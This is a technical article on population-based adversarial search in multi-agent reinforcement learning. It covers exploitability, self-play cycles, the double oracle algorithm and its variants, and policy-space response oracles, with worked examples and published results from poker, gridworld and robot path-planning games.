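# Population-based adversarial search for flaws in multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

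## Policies, best responses and exploitability

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. The agents may be chess or poker players, warehouse robots, or trading programs. Because each agent's reward depends on what the others do, a score means little unless we know who the other agents were. An agent that beat every opponent in training may still lose badly to one it never faced.

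Population-based adversarial search is a family of methods aimed at this problem. They train new agents to find the weaknesses of existing ones, keep the new agents in a stored population, and train further agents against that population. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces one line of these methods back to a planning algorithm from 2003. AlphaStar, the best-known system built on related ideas, reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Judging whether such a search has worked requires a measure of how much weakness remains, which game theory provides.

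### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on the choices of all. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for whatever the agent observes; game theorists also say "strategy". The payoff of a policy is the reward it earns on average, given the policies of the other players. In rock-paper-scissors the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

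| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The other player receives the same numbers with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) compares it with a coordination game in which two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and nothing otherwise. That game is cooperative because all players share one reward. General-sum games allow any mix of shared and opposing interests. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

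A best response is a policy that earns the highest possible payoff against given policies of the other players. For example, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each option a third of the time. The coordination game has three: both players choose A, both choose B, or each tosses a coin to decide, which gives an average payoff of only 5.

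In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy earns at least that value on average against any opponent. This guarantee can fail in other games. In the coordination game, for example, always choosing A is an equilibrium policy, but it earns zero with a partner who follows the other obvious one.

### The formula, and a worked example

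To check whether a set of policies is an equilibrium, hold everyone else's policy fixed, compute a best response for one player, and see whether it pays more than that player's present policy. Then do the same for the next player. The gap is the player's regret: what the best policy would have scored in that situation, minus what the policy in question did score. Summing over the players gives

exploitability(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

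where π lists the policies of all players, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The sum is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Bighashdel and colleagues note that its general name is NashConv, and that "exploitability" is the common word for it in two-player zero-sum games.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, loses to scissors and ties with paper, for an average score of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per game. Always playing rock would score 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and always playing scissors would score 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so paper is the best response, and the player's bias towards rock lets an opponent win an average of 1/4 per game. The formula gives the same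 value if the biased player is paired with one who plays each option a third of the time. Both then score 0, the biased player cannot improve on that, and the other gains 1/4 by switching to paper.

If both players have the same bias, each could gain 1/4 and the sum is 1/2. Some researchers would still report 1/4, because they average the gains over the players. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) both do this. Results from two papers may therefore differ by a factor of two only because one reports the sum and the other the average.

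### Why a failed attack proves little

The formula asks for a maximum over every possible policy. That is easy with three options and hopeless in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers therefore settle for a good response in place of the best one. They freeze the policy under test, the victim, and train an exploiter (or adversary) whose only task is to beat it. With the victim frozen, this is an ordinary learning problem for a single agent. But the exploiter is only one of the policies over which the maximum runs, so

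u(exploiter, victim) ≤ max over π′ of u(π′, victim)

and the exploiter's winnings, apart from sampling error, are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win.

A lower bound on exploitability can still reveal large flaws that match results do not show. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) wrote a simple exploiter that tracks the probability of each hand the opponent may hold and looks one action ahead. They tested it on four programs from computer poker competitions, including those placed second and third in 2016, and found each exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand. In the 2016 competition, less than 24 thousandths per hand had separated the top three programs in their matches.

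The same exploiter could also greatly underestimate how exploitable a program was. When it was limited to four kinds of action against another program, it lost 536 thousandths per hand, although a true best response with the same four would have won 90. When it was allowed 56 bet sizes in the later rounds, it won 2,403 against the same, unchanged program.

Exploiters that learn can also miss flaws because their training falls short. Timbers and colleagues trained one against a chess agent built on the AlphaZero design (self-play combined with search). It beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. They attribute this to the exploiter never winning a first game, which left it with nothing to learn from. The chess agent still had flaws, since even with search it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Even in Leduc poker, a game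 small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, a neural-network exploiter found only about 86 per cent of the exploitability of a player who acts at random.

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one may reflect a weak attacker rather than a robust victim. Bighashdel and colleagues relay the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for policies that survive such attacks, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

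### Self-play and its cycles

The simplest way to train an agent for a game is self-play, in which it plays copies of itself and improves against them. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) points out that this assumes a policy which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in transitive games, where something like a single level of skill determines who wins. It fails in rock-paper-scissors. If an agent always plays rock, the best response is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. Each policy beats the one before it but is still as exploitable as a policy can be. The agent also forgets how to play against earlier opponents, because once its opponent plays only paper, training no longer rewards it for handling rock.

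If the learner instead stores all three policies and trains against an equal mixture of them, no response earns more than 0, so the mixture is an equilibrium. Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, computes a best response at every step to the average of all earlier policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of that average shrinks to zero. This guarantee applies only to the average, which a player carries out by drawing one stored policy at random at the start of each game, and the newest policy on its own may be no less exploitable than earlier ones. The double oracle algorithm also stores policies, but it computes a best response to an equilibrium among them instead of to their average.

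*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of cycling in a learning agent. The agent played ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors in which players could see the last three rounds. The researchers saved 100 versions of the agent during training and played them all against each other. Under plain self-play, each version beat the one just before it and lost to the one just after, and its results against the rest cycled between wins and losses. An agent that trained against the more recent half of its history beat that half but lost to versions just outside it. Ideally, every version would beat all earlier ones and lose to all later ones. Training against the whole history came close to this, with each version beating most of its predecessors, but a variant that favoured recent opponents when sampling the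 history cycled again. The win rates come from one training run per method, which the paper describes as representative.

Forgetting may also explain a flaw that Timbers and colleagues found in their Go agent. Their exploiter won by steering the game to nearly full boards, where the agent would pass, predicting a win, and then lose under the computer's scoring rules. Their best guess is that the agent had encountered such boards only early in self-play and had since forgotten how to play them. Human players would have removed the dead stones and scored those games as wins for the agent.

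*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proves that Go, chess, Dota and StarCraft all contain enormously long cycles, though the policies in them are mostly weak. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts three-way cycles in games from two online chess servers and finds the same overall pattern. A strong player may therefore not encounter the worst cycles.

Regularized self-play is another remedy, and it takes less computation than a population. Each update still raises the expected payoff, but with one penalty for moving far from the previous policy and another for moving far from a reference policy, often the one that chooses actions at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the second penalty pulls the policy straight towards the equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues compared such methods with population methods over 7,000 training runs, in five two-player zero-sum games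 with hidden information that are small enough to compute exploitability exactly. The population methods never did better, and the one derived from double oracle was mostly uncompetitive. The researchers stress that the comparison is limited because four of the five games resemble one another, they tried only the original version of each population method, and training stopped at 10 million steps.

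Work from 2026 has improved regularized and related self-play algorithms, which are policy-gradient methods. The method in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached exploitability more than 15 per cent below that of other policy-gradient methods, with about 5 per cent more computation. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) extends low exploitability to games where rewards are rare and hard to find, but its method introduces a bias in the equilibrium that needs correcting. The cycling of naive self-play is no longer much of a reason to keep a population in two-player zero-sum games of moderate size. The reasons now have to come from larger games or games that are not zero-sum.

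### What "robust" and "diverse" can mean

Researchers who call a policy robust may mean that its exploitability is low, that a newly trained attacker fails to beat it, or that it does well with partners it has never met. These are different properties, but researchers often use evidence for one as evidence for another.

Low exploitability limits a policy's losses against a worst-case opponent, but it does not guarantee good results against the opponents the policy actually meets. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play only ties on average with a player who always chooses rock. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium policy against a badly flawed one, and the near-equilibrium policy won only about 30 per cent of what it could have won.

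Resistance to a trained attacker always depends on that attacker's method and budget, but it allows finer distinctions than exploitability. A strong chess player with one losing line and a player who resigns every game are both maximally exploitable, but the strong player's flaw is harder to find. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter beat their Go agent however much search the agent used, but it had to train for much longer when the agent used more search.

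In cooperative games, success with unfamiliar partners matters most, and self-play does little to improve it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains that when players share a reward, exposing a partner's weakness lowers a player's own score, so self-play avoids exposing weaknesses that zero-sum play would reveal. The usual test is cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs, or different members of a population, play together. In the coordination game, a pair that always chooses A and a pair that always chooses B each score a perfect 10 in self-play, but every agent scores 0 when the pairs swap partners.

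An attacker is a poor substitute for such a test, because an attacker playing as the partner in a cooperative game can lower the score simply by refusing to cooperate. Regret helps to identify the failures that the victim can learn from. It is large when another policy would have scored well with the same partner, and zero when no policy could have scored.

"Diverse" is also ambiguous. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, distinguish behavioural diversity, which concerns the situations policies reach and the actions they take there, from response diversity, which concerns their results against different opponents. Neither implies the other. If rock-paper-scissors had a second kind of scissors, played with the left hand, adding it to the population would introduce a new behaviour but no new results. In a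 maze, a small change in behaviour, such as one different turn, can decide whether an agent gets out.

Balduzzi and colleagues count only differences that change outcomes, which is sensible if the aim is to beat opponents. But the results depend on which opponents are already in the population. In a population of only rock and paper, rock looks like a worse version of paper and a candidate for deletion. Once scissors is added, rock is the only policy that beats it.

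## Double oracle: planning a robot's path against an opponent who places sensors

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm, which finds an equilibrium among its stored policies and then adds best responses to that equilibrium. The paper is about a robot that has to cross a building without being seen.

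The robot has a map and must reach a goal. An opponent has set up sensors, such as cameras, choosing from a known list of possible placements. The robot cannot detect the sensors, so it learns nothing on the way and loses nothing by choosing its whole route at the start. Each step adds a penalty of about 1, and a sensor that sees the robot adds between 10 and 20, depending on its distance. The game is zero-sum, because the robot tries to minimise the total penalty and the opponent tries to maximise it. If the robot always took the same route, the opponent would watch that route, so both sides generally have to randomise. In one example, set in a hall at Carnegie Mellon University with overturned tables as obstacles, the opponent could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. At equilibrium, 4 of these 32 placements together had 99 per cent of the probability.

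### A game too large to write down

Either player's problem is easy if the other's mixture is fixed. With the opponent's mixture fixed, every map cell has a known expected cost for the robot, and a shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost route. Solving for both players at once is hard because the full payoff table has a row for each of the robot's deterministic policies. Even the coarsest map had 54 × 45 = 2,430 cells, with 16 directions of movement in each, which allows up to 16²⁴³⁰, or about 10²⁹²⁶, policies.

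Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can avoid listing the robot's policies by describing its behaviour as how often it takes each action in each cell. But it still requires the cost of every action in every cell for every sensor placement. On the finest map, storing these costs for 32 placements took about 236 of the computer's 512 megabytes of memory. An opponent with two sensors and 100 possible locations has 4,950 placements, which at the same rate would take about 36 gigabytes.

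McMahan and colleagues first adapted Benders' decomposition, an optimisation method from 1962, to build up a set of robot policies one at a time while keeping every sensor placement in memory. Double oracle builds up both the set of policies and the set of sensor placements incrementally.

### The loop and its bounds

An oracle is a procedure that takes the opponent's mixture and returns a best response from the full game. The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's algorithm, and the opponent's simply checked every placement. The algorithm keeps a list of routes and a list of placements. In the restricted game, each player may choose only from its own list. The loop runs as follows:

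1. Put one arbitrary route and one arbitrary placement on the lists.
2. Solve the restricted game by linear programming. This gives a mixture p of routes and a mixture q of placements that are in equilibrium with each other.
3. Find the route r that costs least against q, and the placement c that costs the robot most against p, searching the full game in both cases.
4. If neither is an improvement, stop. Otherwise add r and c to the lists and go back to step 2.

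Let V(p, q) be the robot's expected cost when the players use p and q, and let v be the value of the full game. No route costs less than r against q, so by playing q the opponent makes sure that the robot pays at least V(r, q). No placement costs more than c against p, so by playing p the robot pays at most V(p, c). Therefore

V(r, q) ≤ v ≤ V(p, c)

The gap between the two bounds equals the robot's gain from switching from p to r plus the opponent's gain from switching from q to c. This is the exploitability of the pair (p, q), under the definition that sums over players. Every round produces this value as a by-product, so a user can stop once it is small enough.

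### Why the loop ends at an equilibrium

Suppose that in some round both r and c are already on the lists. Since (p, q) is an equilibrium of the restricted game, no listed route does better than p against q, so V(r, q) ≥ V(p, q). But r is the best of all routes against q, so V(r, q) ≤ V(p, q), and therefore V(r, q) = V(p, q). The same argument for the opponent gives V(p, c) = V(p, q). Neither player can then gain by switching to any other strategy in the full game, so (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium of that game too.

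If r or c is new, at least one list grows. With m routes and n placements in total, and one entry in each list at the start, this can happen in at most m + n − 2 rounds, so the loop must end. *CAP-DO* (2026), a variant, fills the starting lists with actions that a learned model proposes. It keeps the guarantee because the argument holds for any starting lists.

The proof needs exact oracles and an exact solution of each restricted game. It also leaves open whether the loop saves any work. If the lists grow to include everything, double oracle is slower than solving the game directly. McMahan and colleagues expected that many policies would never enter, such as routes that take the robot far out of its way, and tested this on one map at several resolutions:

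| Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 | 15 |

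The largest speed-up in the table, a factor of 476, is partly an artefact, because the linear-programming software ran low on memory on the middle three problems. Double oracle was 30 and 12 times faster on the two smallest problems, which give a fairer comparison. The number of rounds depended little on the size of the map. The robot's oracle took at least 90 per cent of the running time.

### A worked example

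This example adds a fourth action, twig, to rock-paper-scissors. Twig loses to the other three actions and ties with itself. Both players start with only rock on their lists. The bounds below are on the first player's payoff, which that player now wants to maximize.

| Round | Each player's list | Restricted equilibrium | Best response in the full game | Bounds on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
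| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper, which earns 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors, which earns 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 and 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so the restricted equilibrium gives rock no weight. Rock still stays on the list. When scissors is added in round 3, rock beats it, and the equilibrium uses all three actions.

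The loop never adds twig to a list, because twig is never a best response: playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each earns exactly 1 more against any opponent. Twig could be on a list only if it were the arbitrary starting action, in which case the loop would take an extra round and end with twig at zero weight.

A similar idea appeared in the same year in research on co-evolution, evolutionary search in which a candidate's fitness depends on how it does against other evolving candidates. Such searches also cycle and lose abilities they later need again. In *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, Ficici and Pollack proposed a "Nash memory", which stores useful discoveries and combines them into a mixed strategy that steadily approaches the quality of an equilibrium. It worked only for symmetric games, in which both players have the same options. Oliehoek, de Jong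 and Vlassis (2006) removed that restriction in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, and Bighashdel and colleagues credit the 2006 version with allowing searches other than an exact best response.

### Exploitability can rise before it falls

In the example, exploitability stayed at 2 for two rounds and then fell to 0. A user who stopped after round 2 would have gained nothing from the extra computation, and in some other games would have ended up with a more exploitable strategy than at the start. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives such a game with three actions. The second action beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. If both players start with only the first action, each can gain 1 by switching to the second, so exploitability is 2. After both add the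 second action, in the restricted equilibrium both always play it. Each player can then gain 2 by switching to the third, so exploitability rises to 4. In a similar game with ten actions, exploitability rose in every round except the last.

The restricted equilibrium is a poor choice here because it leaves out actions not yet on the lists. McAleer and colleagues address this with anytime double oracle, which solves a separate restricted game for each player. In that game, the player must choose from its list, while the opponent may use any policy in the full game. The solution is the least exploitable mixture that the list allows. Suppose a player in the three-action game has the first two actions and plays the first with probability x. An opponent gains x by answering with the second action and 2(1 − x) by answering with the third. The player minimizes the larger of these gains by making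 them equal, at x = 2/3. If both players do this, each can lose at most 2/3, so the total exploitability is 4/3.

Exploitability cannot rise under this rule, because the policy lists only grow and every mixture possible in one round remains possible in the next. The algorithm also reaches an equilibrium in a finite game. However, each restricted game now contains all of the opponent's policies, which double oracle was meant to avoid. In large games, the researchers therefore approximate the unrestricted opponent with a policy that learns during the round.

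A safeguard that needs less computation is to keep the least exploitable mixture found so far and ignore later ones that are worse. In the three-action game, this would hold exploitability at 2 rather than lower it to 4/3. When McAleer and colleagues tried it with learned best responses, it did slightly worse than their anytime method.

### Games that need exponentially many rounds

A limit of m + n − 2 rounds doesn't guarantee a practical running time when m and n are extremely large. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) constructed games in which the loop does take an extremely large number of rounds.

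In one of them, each player secretly names a whole number below some limit. The higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number allowed. Suppose both lists run up to 5. The restricted equilibrium is to name 5, and the best response is 6, which wins 2, while any larger number wins only 1. The lists therefore grow by one number at a time. If players enter their numbers as k binary digits, the description of the game grows only in proportion to k, but the number of choices grows as 2ᵏ. With 30 digits and random starting numbers, the loop would need hundreds of millions of rounds on average. Stopping early does not help, because each player can still gain 2 by naming the next number until the lists reach the limit.

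Every best response and every restricted equilibrium in this game is unique, so no tie-breaking rule would help. The result is weaker for zero-sum tree-form games, where no two sequences of moves lead to the same position, because the proof assumes the worst starting policies and the worst choice at every tie. The proof also relies on the algorithm adding responses that gain nothing, so it fails if the algorithm accepts only responses that improve the payoff by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether that change would guarantee a reasonable number of rounds.

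They also point out that in practice the algorithm tends to need only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play in games far too large to enumerate. The usual explanation is that many games have equilibria that mix only a few policies. *Contested Route Planning* (2025), which applies double oracle to routing against an opponent who tries to block the way, notes that this is often true of route-planning and patrolling games on real-world networks. But McAleer and colleagues describe a large version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium uses every action equally, so any method that adds one deterministic policy at a time has to add them all.

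### Adding actions instead of whole policies

Games with many decision points are difficult even when each decision is simple, because the number of policies grows exponentially. A deterministic policy fixes an action for every situation the player might face, so 3 actions in each of 10 situations give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies. In double oracle, a player mixes whole policies by drawing one at the start of the game and following it to the end.

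*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the double oracle loop can add more policies than it needs. Player 1 chooses which of two games of rock-paper-scissors to play, and player 2 sees the choice before both make their moves. Player 2 has nine deterministic policies, one for each combination of a move in the first game and a move in the second. With the usual payoffs, the three policies that play the same move in both games would be enough, because a player who picks among them at random is unexploitable. But the loop added all nine in 122 of 150 runs from random starting policies.

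Their algorithm, extensive-form double oracle, uses the stored policies only as a source of actions. In each situation, the restricted game allows any action that at least one stored policy takes there, and players can randomize separately in each situation. If player 2 has stored "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", the restricted game includes all nine combinations. Each round except the last must add a new action somewhere, and the maximum number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of situations players can distinguish, whereas the known limit for ordinary double oracle grows exponentially. In Leduc poker, with exact best responses, the new algorithm reached an exploitability of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds that ordinary double oracle needed.

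Counting rounds makes the method look more efficient than it is, because each of its rounds requires solving a larger restricted game. If the stored policies together use most of the available actions, solving that game is about as hard as solving the original. The gains depend on the game having equilibria that use few actions in most situations. One of the games in which McAleer and colleagues compared total computation was a version of Leduc poker with every action duplicated, which favors an algorithm that can leave out the duplicates.

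Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, found that the total work can still be exponential. In the version they analysed, the algorithm halves its error tolerance each time the restricted game expands. The error of the usual solvers is guaranteed to shrink only with the square root of the number of iterations, so each halving can take four times as many iterations. Their alternative, periodic double oracle, runs the solver for a set number of iterations before looking for new actions, and its total work grows only polynomially. In poker and board games, it converged much faster than earlier double oracle methods and was competitive with, but not clearly better than, the best methods that work on the whole game from the start. They also trace the general approach to sequence-form double oracle, a 2014 algorithm that added sequences of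 actions.

### Virtual double oracle

Each of these algorithms needs a rule for what to do with the existing mixture when it adds a new policy. Classical double oracle discards the mixture and solves the enlarged game from scratch. Online double oracle, a variant from 2022, gives each policy a weight instead of solving the restricted game exactly. After each round of play, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the policy's payoff, then looks for a new policy. When it adds one, it resets all the weights to be equal, which discards what it had learned about the older policies.

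*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) replaces the reset by giving the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the beginning. Computing this weight takes a single evaluation rather than a replay of every past round. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so a policy's total payoff over 1,000 past rounds is 1,000 times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture in those rounds. For example, if two existing policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new policy's reconstructed weight is 3, the three are played 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. A reset would give each a third and lose the 2:1 preference between the older two.

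Let T be the number of rounds and k the number of policies on the longer of the two final lists. Online double oracle guarantees that exploitability shrinks in proportion to √(k ln k / T). Wang and colleagues improve this to √(k / T). In Leduc, where k was about 130, the difference is a factor of about 2.2, ignoring constants. The improved rate depends on a condition about how much weight newly added policies receive. The researchers have not proved that this condition always holds, though their measurements support it. The guarantee also covers only deviations to policies already on the lists, so a strong response that the oracle has not yet found could still exploit the result.

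The measured gains are smaller and less regular than expected from the formulas. The table gives exploitability after each player had computed a best response 200 times with an exact oracle. The figures are averaged over the two players and given as a fraction of the game's largest payoff. The "online" column shows results for a version that differs from virtual double oracle only in its reset. In these tests, both methods searched for new policies at intervals rather than after every round.

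| Game | Online | Virtual | Virtual, discounted | Classical double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc, eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 | 0.0050 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Liar's Dice, five-sided | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | about 0 |

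Virtual double oracle cut exploitability by between 24 and 44 per cent in four of the six games. It made almost no difference in Kuhn poker, and in Colonel Blotto, where players divide coins between battlefields, it was more than three times as exploitable as the version with the reset. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the reconstructed weights becoming too concentrated. As the history grows, the weights concentrate more on whichever policy did best against the opponent's past average. The discounted version reduces that history's influence, which fixed the problem in Blotto. But the researchers chose the discount for each game after seeing the results, and have no rule for setting it in advance.

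Classical double oracle had the lowest exploitability in all six games. These games are small enough for linear programming to solve every restricted game exactly, so there is little reason to use the new method on them. It is more useful in larger games, where both the solver and the oracle are approximate. Wang and colleagues simulated an imperfect oracle by replacing its action with a random one in a tenth of situations. With this oracle, undiscounted virtual double oracle had an exploitability of 0.031 in Leduc, compared with 0.022 for the reset. Heavy discounting lowered virtual double oracle's exploitability to 0.017.

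## Policy-space response oracles in gridworld games and poker

Double oracle needs a best response in every round, and in a large game the only practical way to get one is to train it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained these responses in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They designed their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), to correct a fault they had measured in agents that learn alongside each other.

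### Agents that rely on a familiar partner

In independent reinforcement learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment and tries to increase its own reward. Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits and may come to depend on them. To measure this dependence, Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training run several times, changing only the random seed. They then had player 1 from every run play 100 episodes with player 2 from every run, and recorded each pair's average combined score in a joint-policy-correlation matrix. If D is the average of the diagonal cells, where the players trained together, and O is the average of the other cells, where they came from different runs, the proportional loss is (D − O) / D.

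They ran this cross-play test in gridworld games, where agents move between the squares of a small map. In laser tag, an agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and can fire a beam. Hitting the other agent twice earns a point and sends that agent back to a starting place. The table compares independent agents with agents trained by a parallel version of PSRO.

| Game | Independent, trained together | Independent, strangers | Loss | PSRO version, strangers | Loss |
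|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 91.49 | none |

The losses given for the middle map are the published figures, but the published averages imply losses of about 61 and 13 per cent. With either set of figures, independent agents lost much more, and their losses grew with the size of the map, as each agent saw a smaller share of it.

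Agents did not overfit in the last two games, presumably because neither agent's success depends much on what the other does. In those games the PSRO version scored 6 and 14 per cent less with unfamiliar agents than independent agents did, so training against a population lowered scores and brought no benefit. In laser tag, being tagged carries no penalty, so a lower total means that the two players together made fewer tags. The laser tag scores therefore measure reliance on a familiar opponent, not exploitability.

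### The loop, and three changes to double oracle

PSRO keeps a list of policies for each player and runs as follows:

1. Start each list with a policy that acts at random.
2. For each player in turn, train a new policy. At the start of every training episode, draw the other players' policies from the current mixture over their lists.
3. Add the new policies to the lists.
4. Play the new policies against the stored ones and enter the average payoffs in a table.
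5. Compute a new mixture for each player from the table, and go back to step 2.

The first change PSRO makes to double oracle is to learn the responses. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, since the other players' policies stay fixed during training. But learned responses are only approximate, so double oracle's guarantee no longer holds, and PSRO may stop finding improvements only because training got stuck.

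Second, PSRO estimates payoffs by simulation. The payoffs between neural policies in a long game aren't known in advance, so the algorithm plays each matchup many times and averages the results, which adds sampling error to the payoff table.

The third change lets the user choose any rule for turning the table into a mixture. Lanctot and colleagues call this rule the meta-strategy solver. Several older algorithms are PSRO with a particular solver.

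### What each solver trains against

Suppose a population for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper. A Nash solver, which makes PSRO equivalent to double oracle, puts all the weight on paper, so the next response is scissors. A uniform solver, which makes PSRO a form of fictitious play, gives each policy half the weight. Against that mixture paper earns 1/2 and scissors earns 0, so the next response is another copy of paper. Scissors becomes the only best response once the population holds three copies of paper, and with learned responses each copy requires a full training run. A solver that puts all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, which cycles.

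The Nash solver finds scissors faster, but the learner never plays against rock, so it is not rewarded for handling it well. In a larger game, a response trained against an equilibrium gets no practice in situations that the equilibrium avoids. If the game has several equilibria, the response may also do well against one and fail against the others.

Lanctot and colleagues' remedy is to keep some weight on every stored policy. Their preferred solver, projected replicator dynamics, starts from an equation that biologists use for competing populations. If xₖ is the weight on policy k, then

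rate of change of xₖ = xₖ × (payoff of policy k − average payoff of the mixture)

so policies that do better than average gain weight. After each small step, the solver moves the mixture to the nearest one in which every policy has at least γ/n, where n is the number of policies and γ is a number chosen in advance. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each gets at least 4 per cent. With only rock and paper, rock keeps 20 per cent. Scissors is still the best response, earning 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but in a richer game a policy that beat paper without losing to rock would now earn more than one that only beat paper.

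The floor moves the mixture away from equilibrium, and its best setting depends on the aim. In poker, exploitability was lowest at γ = 0.4, while winnings against fixed opponents were highest at γ = 0.1. Solvers for general-sum games involve further choices, covered in the section on bargaining.

The laser tag results come from the parallel version, called deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once, each against the levels below. On the largest map, three levels gave a loss of 24.6 per cent, five gave 15.6 and ten gave 15.0, so most of the improvement came between three and five levels. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the top-level policy without the mixture. Its loss was 14.7 and 27 per cent on the two smaller maps, much higher than the mixture's, but 11.8 per cent on the largest, slightly lower than the mixture's.

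### Poker

Leduc poker uses six cards. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears between the two rounds of betting. Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that trains a second network to imitate the average of the agent's past responses.

Both PSRO methods reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play at the start, but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with the less exploitable strategy. The researchers attribute this to PSRO mixing whole policies, while the averaging network in neural fictitious self-play can learn separate probabilities for each situation deep in the game. Extensive-form double oracle later addressed this weakness in PSRO. As a benchmark, the researchers ran counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard poker-solving method that repeatedly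 sweeps the whole game tree. After 500 sweeps, the players' possible gains from deviating summed to 0.064 chips in the two-player game and 0.194 in the three-player game.

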